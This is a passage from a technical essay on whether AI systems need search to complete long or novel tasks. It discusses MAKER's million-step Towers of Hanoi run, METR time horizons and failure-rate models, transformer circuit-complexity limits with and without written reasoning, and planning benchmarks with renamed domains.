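
All four date from 2025, so the numbers are a poor guide to current models. Although the word sequences were new, every step used the same procedure. The results therefore concern long, familiar work and don't directly support the claim that novel tasks require search.

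### A million steps without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, published later in 2025, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without special training in reasoning, to complete the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. In earlier tests, a single model had to produce the whole solution, and success rates fell sharply beyond five or six disks.

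Their system, MAKER, makes a separate call to the model for every move:

1. The model receives the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current positions of the disks. It doesn't see the rest of the history.
2. It gives the next move and the positions that would result.
3. The system discards answers that are too long or in the wrong format, because these are often signs of confusion.
4. It keeps asking for new answers until one is three votes ahead of every other.
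5. It passes the winning positions to the next call.

If each answer is correct with probability p, and all the wrong answers agree with one another (the worst case), the correct answer gets k votes ahead first with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k).

With an error rate of 0.1% and without voting, the chance of a perfect run would be about 1 in 10^456. Requiring a lead of two votes would raise that chance to 35%, and a lead of three would raise it to 99.9%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so longer tasks don't need many more votes per step.

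Voting works only if the model is usually right and its errors tend to fall on different steps in different attempts. If the model produces a wrong move more often than the right one, extra votes make the wrong move more likely to win. In a preliminary test, the researchers ran the model twice on 10,000 steps and found no step where it failed both times. In the full run, one step still needed 18 rounds of votes.

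MAKER shows that a model can carry out a known procedure reliably over a very long horizon, but not that it can find a new one. Meyerson and colleagues call these abilities "execution" and "insight", and they supplied the strategy so that they could study execution alone. In a well-known strategy for an even number of disks, the solver repeats two steps until the puzzle is complete. It moves the smallest disk one peg along, always in the same direction, and then makes the only legal move that doesn't involve that disk.

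The puzzle also shows why counting sequences is misleading. A player usually has three legal moves, so there are roughly 10^500,000 sequences of this length, yet a two-line rule picks out the right one. MAKER generates several answers for each move, but it never compares where different moves would lead, so the voting isn't search in the narrow sense. Dividing an unfamiliar task into steps this simple is harder. The researchers had promising early results with models that split large multiplications into smaller ones, but leave the general problem open.

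### Robots with several stages to complete

A robot's task usually has far fewer stages, but each is much less reliable. π0.5 and APT succeeded at slightly more than 80% of tasks. If success at one task didn't affect the next, a robot with an 80% success rate would complete two in a row 64% of the time and five in a row 33% of the time. In practice, success at one task often does affect the next. For example, APT moved on before finishing the first task, an error that tests of single tasks can't reveal.

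Small improvements in each stage therefore matter a great deal. For example, basing actions on delayed observations raised success on single simulated tasks from 69% to 94%. At those rates, the chance of completing five such tasks in a row would rise from 16% to 73%.

Corrections and practice also reduce errors. In November 2025, the robotics company Physical Intelligence reported on a policy that learned from demonstrations, from people who took over when it made mistakes, and from its own attempts. Robots running the policy folded laundry, assembled boxes and made espresso. On some of the hardest tasks, the extra training more than doubled the number of tasks completed in a given time and roughly halved the failure rate. If a robot's failure rate per stage fell from 10% to 5%, its chance of completing five stages in a row would rise from 59% to 77%.

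The robots had practised these tasks, so the improvement is evidence about recovery in long, familiar tasks. The failures on untrained combinations of objects, regions and instructions are more relevant to novelty. But the policies in those tests often went to the wrong object at the first stage, so accumulated errors did not cause those failures.

### The length of task that agents complete

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tests agents on software tasks and measures each task's length by how long it takes a human expert. It fits a curve to an agent's success rate on tasks of different lengths, and the agent's 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve predicts success half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the time horizon measures difficulty, not how long the agent works. Agents usually finish several times faster than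 people.

The figures below come from METR and from three accounts of its results: Ord (2025), *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*; Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*; and Faisal (2026), *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.

| Model | Date of METR's result | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | March 2025 | 59 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
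| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About a working week |

The horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. According to Faisal, it now doubles about every 3.6 months.

The recent figures are less precise than the older ones. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In January 2026, METR (2026) had measured human completion times for only five of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours and was using estimates for the rest. It has since added much longer tasks. The scale may also be uneven. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly changes as the time humans need rises from two to 30 minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier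 than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

METR's typical long task resembles debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only in light of what the agent has already tried. Such tasks have long horizons in the sense relevant here because their steps depend on one another. METR doesn't count 1,000 separate one-hour problems as a 1,000-hour task, because different people or agents could do them in parallel.

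### Whether agents fail at a constant rate

Ord tested whether METR's results fit the simplest model of failure, in which an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of work, measured in human time. Its 50% horizon, h, is then a half-life, and it completes a task of length t with probability

0.5^(t/h).

Under the model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, and the 80% horizon is 32% as long as the 50% horizon. METR estimated these horizons at 15 and 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a ratio of 25%, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. He took the overall fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts that all have to go right, and that agents were poor at recovering from mistakes.

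People did not fit the pattern. They completed about half of the tasks lasting an hour and a half. At a constant failure rate, they would have completed about 0.4% of 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%. (Ord's predicted figure is 6.25%, because from three hours on he halves the success rate with each doubling of length instead of squaring it.) Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting mistakes, or that the average might combine people of different abilities.

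In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate. A new analysis of METR's data had added a number k to the model, which makes the chance of success

0.5^((t/h)^k).

The failure rate is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. The estimates of k were around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. The table shows what these values imply for an agent or person with a 50% horizon of one hour.

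| Length of task | Constant rate (k = 1) | AI agents (k = 0.6) | People (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 94% | 86% | 76% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| 12 hours | 0.02% | 5% | 18% |

These curves don't refute the drift argument, which implies a constant or rising failure rate, even though they appear to show a falling one. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the curves can't establish how the failure rate changes within a task. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy, with a 10% chance of failure in each hour, and half are hard, with a 90% chance. The agent gets through the first hour in 50% of all tasks and through both hours in 41%. The failure rate therefore appears to fall from 50% in the first hour to 18% in the second, even though the rate is constant within each task, because most of the hard tasks have already failed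 by the second hour.

On METR's tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had been an independent coin toss, six attempts at a task would all have had the same result only about 3% of the time. Much of the failure on long tasks therefore comes from particular tasks the agent can't do, rather than from accumulated random errors.

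Zhao describes another 2026 analysis that used repeated attempts at the same task to correct for differences in difficulty. It found that failure rates rose within tasks instead of falling. This correction works only if the first hour of a long task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested the equivalent assumption on a task whose steps a computer could check. In four experiments with two reasoning models, asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the steps that both versions shared. The longer lists of inputs in the prompt seemed to account for the largest part of the effect. A model can therefore do worse on a longer task from the start, before it has made any mistakes that could accumulate.

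### Long tasks that are also new

METR's software tasks come closer to testing novelty than adding numbers or moving disks, since the agent has to work out the steps. But the parts of each task may be familiar, and METR doesn't sort the tasks by how much they resemble an agent's training. The agents can also write out their reasoning, run programs and try again after a failure. Their success shows that trained systems can complete long tasks with interdependent steps, but not whether a reactive policy could.

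METR's latest results, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), include more open-ended work. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning has produced large gains in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but it is harder to use where success is vaguely defined or takes a long time to confirm.

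Designing a useful new test is both long and novel, but these failures don't by themselves show that search would help, because an agent that searches also has to tell good candidates from bad ones. If a model can't judge whether a proposed test would be useful, generating a hundred proposals won't help it choose. METR's staff could separate the problem of generating designs from that of judging them by picking the best of many designs from the same model. If some of those designs were useful, the model would need better judgement to benefit from search. If none were, the difficulty would lie in generating good designs.

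## Policies that write out their reasoning before acting

The agents in METR's tests can write out their reasoning before they act. The model behind such an agent looks reactive because it maps the text so far to the next token. But in its written reasoning, the agent can list several plans, follow one until it fails and go back to another, which looks like search.

### One token or one action

Whether such a system searches depends partly on what counts as an action. Suppose a delivery robot uses a language model to choose a corridor. The model could write "north" at once, or first write that the office is north of the lift, without comparing possible futures in either case. It would compare them if it first wrote that the west corridor ends at a locked door, the east one leads to the loading bay and the north one leads to the office, and then chose north.

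For long tasks, it is more useful to count only the robot's movements as actions and to treat the text as part of choosing them. If each token were also an action, a reactive policy could produce all three answers, since the text so far would be the state and each token could follow directly from it. Almost nothing would then count as search, because even a chess program's search is made up of individual instructions simpler than these. When only movements count as actions, the first answer is reactive unless the network searches internally, the second is inference without search, and the third is a search carried out through reactive steps.

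Supporters of search can point out that these models do much better on hard problems when they write out their reasoning first. Defenders of reactive policies can reply that the text is a form of memory, like Blockhead's markers, and that each step is still a direct response to what is in view. On the amortised view, the model has already learned in training which steps are worth writing, and practice can shorten them, as it did when Qwen3-4B learned shortcuts for simplifying circuits. The two sides disagree about whether the text helps because it holds alternatives or only because it holds intermediate results.

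### What one pass can compute

A transformer sends its input through the same number of layers however long the input is. Computer scientists therefore compare one pass to a circuit of fixed depth, where depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. The class TC0 contains the problems that such circuits can solve with polynomially many AND, OR, NOT and majority gates, where each gate can have any number of inputs. A majority gate computes whether more than half of its inputs are 1. These gates let a circuit count, so TC0 includes adding, multiplying and sorting numbers.

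According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place transformers that answer without written steps inside TC0. These results usually assume limited precision, meaning the number of digits the network keeps for each value grows only logarithmically with input length.

Suppose there are 2,000 numbered boxes, each containing the number of a box. The model has to start at box 1, go to the box whose number is inside, and repeat this 1,000 times. A network that took one step per layer would need 1,000 layers, but it can use fewer by doubling the number of steps it covers in each round. The first round works out where two steps lead from every box, the second combines these results to cover four steps, and the third covers eight. Ten rounds are enough for 1,000 steps, and 20 for a million. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) cites experiments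 in which small transformers learned something similar, keeping a set of reachable points for each point in a graph and expanding it exponentially with each layer.

Each doubling of the chain's length still takes another round, so a fixed number of layers is eventually too few. Following pointers is among the hardest problems in L, the class of problems that a computer can solve with only enough memory for a few positions in the input. No other method can therefore avoid needing more layers for longer chains unless TC0 contains all of L.

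The theory concerns growth, so it doesn't rule out a particular network following 1,000 pointers. He, Fan and colleagues (2026) measured how far small networks get on a related problem in *Ceiling of a Task*. The network has to name which of 60 possible orientations an object ends up in after a series of rotations. Each rotation works like a pointer from one orientation to the next. Without written steps, networks with two, four and eight layers kept track of about 8, 30 and 110 rotations, respectively. If that trend continued, about 26 layers would be enough for 1,000.

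Training also doesn't always find a solution that a network could compute. For a different set of 60 operations, a circuit of fixed depth can solve the problem for sequences of any length, but the trained networks were right only 25% of the time on sequences of 128 operations.

### What written steps add

The pointer task is easy when the model writes out its steps. It writes down each box number, looks up that box and writes the next number. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) analyzes how much more a transformer can compute depending on how many steps it writes.

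| Written steps for an input of length n | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to log n | Only problems in L |
| Proportional to n | Everything a machine with a fixed number of internal states can, and possibly more |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |

The proof of the last row uses a transformer that simulates a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each token records the machine's internal state, the symbol it writes and the direction it moves. To produce the next token, the network adds up the past moves to find the machine's position on the tape, looks up the symbol last written there and applies the machine's rule.

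Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved a similar result for networks that store numbers to a fixed number of digits. With T written steps, such a network can compute anything that a circuit of T gates can.

These proofs show that suitable parameters exist, not that training finds them. Merrill and Sabharwal also assume an idealised form of attention, the mechanism a transformer uses to look back at earlier text. A trained model may make lookup errors, which can accumulate over a long chain.

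He and colleagues prove a converse, that if someone replaces a model's written steps with text that doesn't depend on them, such as filler, its accuracy falls to what a circuit of fixed depth can achieve. In the rotation task, networks trained to write each orientation solved sequences of every length up to 128 rotations. When the researchers erased the written steps, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the 1.7% expected from guessing. Networks that wrote down only some of the orientations did no better than guessing.

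This limits amortised planning. If a task is serial in this sense, no amount of training will let a fixed network solve it for inputs of every length in one pass, or by writing only a few tokens.

But neither the pointer task nor the rotation task gives the model alternatives to choose between. The model has to work something out when it acts, as Ginsberg argued an agent must, but it never has to compare possible futures. So a task can require written steps without requiring search.

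A small change to the boxes makes search useful. Suppose each box contains two numbers and the task is to find a route to a red box. The model may follow one number, reach a dead end and have to go back. If it keeps a list of the boxes it has visited, it follows at most 4,000 numbers. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* proves that a transformer with two layers can carry out this kind of depth-first search one written step at a time, and that one layer is not enough. Each step of the search can therefore be very simple.

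Jonsson and Bäckström's theorem about compact policies still applies to a fixed model that writes only polynomially many tokens, as it does to any brief search.

### Which assumptions still stand

Most of the limits on what a single pass can compute assume that TC0 is smaller than L or P, which nobody has proved. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) calls it a central open question to find an explicit problem that constant-depth threshold circuits can't solve with polynomially many gates.

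Other assumptions about hard problems failed along with the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (Chukhin, 2026) lists a stronger version of the hypothesis and the 3SUM conjecture, which said that finding three numbers that add up to zero in a list of n numbers takes roughly n² steps. The results about transformers use none of these assumptions. The new algorithms have also helped to prove that some problems are hard, though only slightly. *Circuit Lower Bounds for Extended Gate Bases from Subexponential Counting* (Wu and Wang, 2026) constructs a problem for which the number of gates must grow a little faster than the input, and the problem comes from a class far larger than P.

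One limit doesn't depend on any assumption. Li and colleagues show that if a network computes with a fixed number of digits, one pass is no more powerful than a fixed-depth circuit without majority gates. Such circuits need more than polynomially many gates to tell whether a list of bits contains an odd number of 1s. Two rows of boxes, one for "even" and one for "odd", turn this question into a chain of pointers. Each 0 points to the next box in the same row, and each 1 points to the next box in the other row. These networks therefore can't follow pointer chains of every length in one pass.

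In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly that progress on many important tasks, including sequential decisions, requires more steps in sequence, and that adding parallel computation is not enough. Their stricter definition of "inherently serial" excludes the pointer task because doubling solves it in few rounds. One of their examples is Rule 110, in which a row of cells, each on or off, changes repeatedly according to eight simple rules. Under the usual assumptions, no method can predict a distant row in far fewer rounds than it takes to compute the rows in between.

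Liu and colleagues also prove that good decisions in some Markov decision processes require serial computation. They note that their results concern worst cases, and that a parallel method may solve most practical examples or come close enough.

If a hypothesis from 1990 is true, a model that solves every 3-SAT formula must write an almost exponential amount of text. In its modern form, the hypothesis states that no algorithm solves every such formula with n variables in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps, for any fixed ε above zero. According to Merrill and Sabharwal, an ordinary computer can simulate t written steps in roughly t² steps, so a model that wrote much less would yield an algorithm faster than the hypothesis allows. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) argue in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* that this hypothesis, which is weaker than the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), remains plausible.

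### Retrieval, planning and renamed tasks

*PlanBench* (2022) was an early test of whether language models can plan. It presents standard planning problems in words, and a program checks the answers. Its Blocks World problems are small, with at most five blocks, and each can be solved in 16 steps or fewer. A version called Mystery Blocksworld keeps the rules but renames the objects and relations (*From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans*, 2026). *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) concluded that the models of the time could not plan on their own even in a simple domain.

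Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, attributed such failures to "universal approximate retrieval", meaning that models reconstruct plausible text from similar text in their training data instead of working out a plan. When GPT-4 improved on Blocks World, he asked whether it was searching for plans or just retrieving better, and proposed renaming the problem's objects and actions to find out. If he is right, these models produce something close to the cached responses that, according to the argument for search, must fail on novel tasks.

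Changing "lift" to "frell" and "clear" to "mip" throughout a block-stacking problem doesn't affect which moves solve it or how much work a search program does to find them. But the problem no longer resembles anything people have written about stacking blocks, so a model that depends on familiar phrases loses most of the help they gave.

A model may pass the test without planning if it recognises a famous puzzle from its structure despite the new names. It may also plan and still fail because unfamiliar words are harder to keep track of.

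### Recent models against classical planners

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, used much harder problems. They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The Blocks World tasks had up to 477 blocks, and some plans ran to more than 1,000 steps. Each model received the formal rules, the task, advice on common mistakes and two worked examples from other domains, but could not use tools. The classical planners, which search, had 30 minutes per task. In the renamed version of the tasks, random strings replaced every name.

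| System | Standard tasks solved (of 360) | Renamed tasks solved (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |

These results refute the claim that language models can't plan, at least if planning means producing valid plans for new problems. They are also evidence that retrieval doesn't fully explain the models' success. In its written reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised four of the renamed domains, including Blocks World and Sokoban, and never recognised the other four. After renaming, it solved seven fewer tasks in each group, so recognition doesn't seem to explain its success.

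The names still help Gemini, which wrote much more on the renamed tasks, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens. The planners used far less compute, often finishing in seconds on one processor.

Corrêa et al. think GPT-5's large lead over GPT-4.1 is probably due to its training on problems that require reasoning. But the two models differ in other ways, so the lead is weak evidence about written reasoning itself. A cleaner comparison comes from He et al., who posed the rotation task in words to a single model, Qwen3-32B. With written reasoning, it named the right orientation 62% of the time after four rotations and 29% after eight. Without written reasoning, or with filler in its place, accuracy never exceeded 3%. Predicting the result of a sequence of actions is only part of planning, but any written search relies on it.

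Other results are less impressive. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, gradually renamed the relations in Blocks World problems, and a model's share of valid plans fell from 67.5% to 40.0%. The additional failures all came from actions that were in the wrong format or weren't possible at that point. This suggests the model had trouble keeping track of the unfamiliar rules, which isn't the same as being unable to plan.

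*EvoPlan* (2026) reports that a language model planning directly solved none of the renamed Blocks World tasks. A system that combined Qwen3-32B with an evolutionary search over formal plans solved 74.0% of one renamed set and 78.7% of another.

*MindTopo* (2026) tests reasoning about knots, enclosures and other spatial relations. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 49.8% of the planning tasks, and the next best model in 19.8%. On the easy level, GPT-6 Astra reached 81.9% and people 99.9%. A model that plans well on one kind of problem may therefore plan poorly on another.

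### Whether the text contains search

Models that produce long plans might be searching for them as they write out their reasoning, or they might be following a known method. Corrêa and colleagues found that in Blocks World, Gemini often puts every block on the table and then builds the required stacks. This method is nearly the same as Gupta and Nau's two-rule policy. The model has to write to keep track of hundreds of blocks, but it has no alternatives to compare.

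*Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about earlier versions of Gemini. The length of their text grew in proportion to the complexity of the plan, whereas exhaustive search would usually grow exponentially. In that text, the models traced each tower down to the required block, dealing with one obstacle after another. The study describes this as a serial algorithm that uses the text as working memory.

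Results in the puzzle-like domains are mixed. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 25 of the 45 Floortile tasks, compared with 21 for the best planner. The trained graph policies described earlier solved at most 20% of similar tasks without search, so writing out reasoning may help where choosing an action immediately fails. In Sokoban, Gemini solved only 15 tasks, compared with 22 for the best planner.

Reasoning models backtrack in their text. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) compared five of them with five ordinary models on 100 tasks, defining backtracking as abandoning one approach and trying another. The reasoning models wrote nearly twice as many sentences, and a larger share of them were backtracking. Another language model did the labelling, as in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026), so the counts measure what the text looks like.

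Models don't always backtrack when it would help. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) studied models that had learned from a mixture of direct and backtracking solutions. Which style they used depended more on irrelevant wording than on the structure of the problem. Starting the text with "Let" instead of "To" could change its length and structure, and whether the answer was right. The models backtracked on factual questions, where it hurt, and backtracked too little on arithmetic with altered rules, where it helped.

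A model can also search without writing the search down. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) examined a network that repeats its layers several times before answering and writes no intermediate text. Its internal activity moved among candidate answers, settled on one and sometimes reversed that choice. The study suggests that written reasoning in other models may be a "lossy narration" of a similar process. If so, a lack of backtracking in the text is weak evidence that the model didn't search.

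### Whether the answer depends on the text

Erasing the written reasoning also greatly reduces accuracy outside artificial tasks. He and colleagues replaced the reasoning of four open models with filler and then made them answer immediately. Accuracy fell by 52 to 60 percentage points on a set of 500 mathematics problems and by 82 points for one model on a harder set. Shuffling the sentences made almost no difference, but shuffling the tokens reduced accuracy as much as erasing everything.

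The sentence result occurs because the text usually states the answer by the end, so the model only has to find that sentence. When Qwen3-32B received just the first half of its text, it answered 33% of the harder problems correctly, and the answer had already appeared in 38% of the texts. These experiments show that the final answer relies on the text, but not whether the model reached that answer by comparing alternatives, since erasing a straightforward calculation would reduce accuracy in the same way.

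*Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (2026) gives more specific evidence that some written choices steer the rest of the work. An ordinary model generated the text, except at a small number of tokens where a reasoning model took over. Words that set out a plan made up only 1.9% of the ordinary model's text but a third of the tokens that the reasoning model replaced. A few such corrections changed the long calculations that followed.

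In other cases, the final answer does not match the written reasoning. *SafeInferCom* (2026) describes models for robot planning that write a valid plan, keep deliberating and then give an invalid one. The models can also give a valid final plan when their reasoning contains none. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) cites evidence that training on logically invalid reasoning can still improve performance, so part of the benefit of written reasoning may not come from what the steps mean.

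### Separating search from other written work

Researchers could use the two kinds of box to test directly whether the text records a search. In one set of problems, each box would contain one number, and in the other it would contain two, with only one route to the red box. They would keep the correct route the same length and vary the number of dead ends. A record of a search should get longer as dead ends are added, whereas a model that picks the right number each time would write about the same amount.

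Researchers would also need to change the text while the model is still writing it. After the model writes that one branch is a dead end and another is open, they could swap the two verdicts and let it continue. If the model uses the comparison, it should take the branch now marked open, and changing an irrelevant detail should not affect its choice.

Even a positive result would show only that this model searches. To test whether search is necessary, researchers could train a second model to write only the successful route, with the same total computation for each problem. They would test both models on new layouts, along with the three conditions in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026): answering directly, reasoning in writing, and recording the explored states in files. If the second model did as well as the first, written search would not be necessary for these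 problems. If it failed mainly on layouts with many dead ends, and more training didn't help, the case for search would be much stronger.
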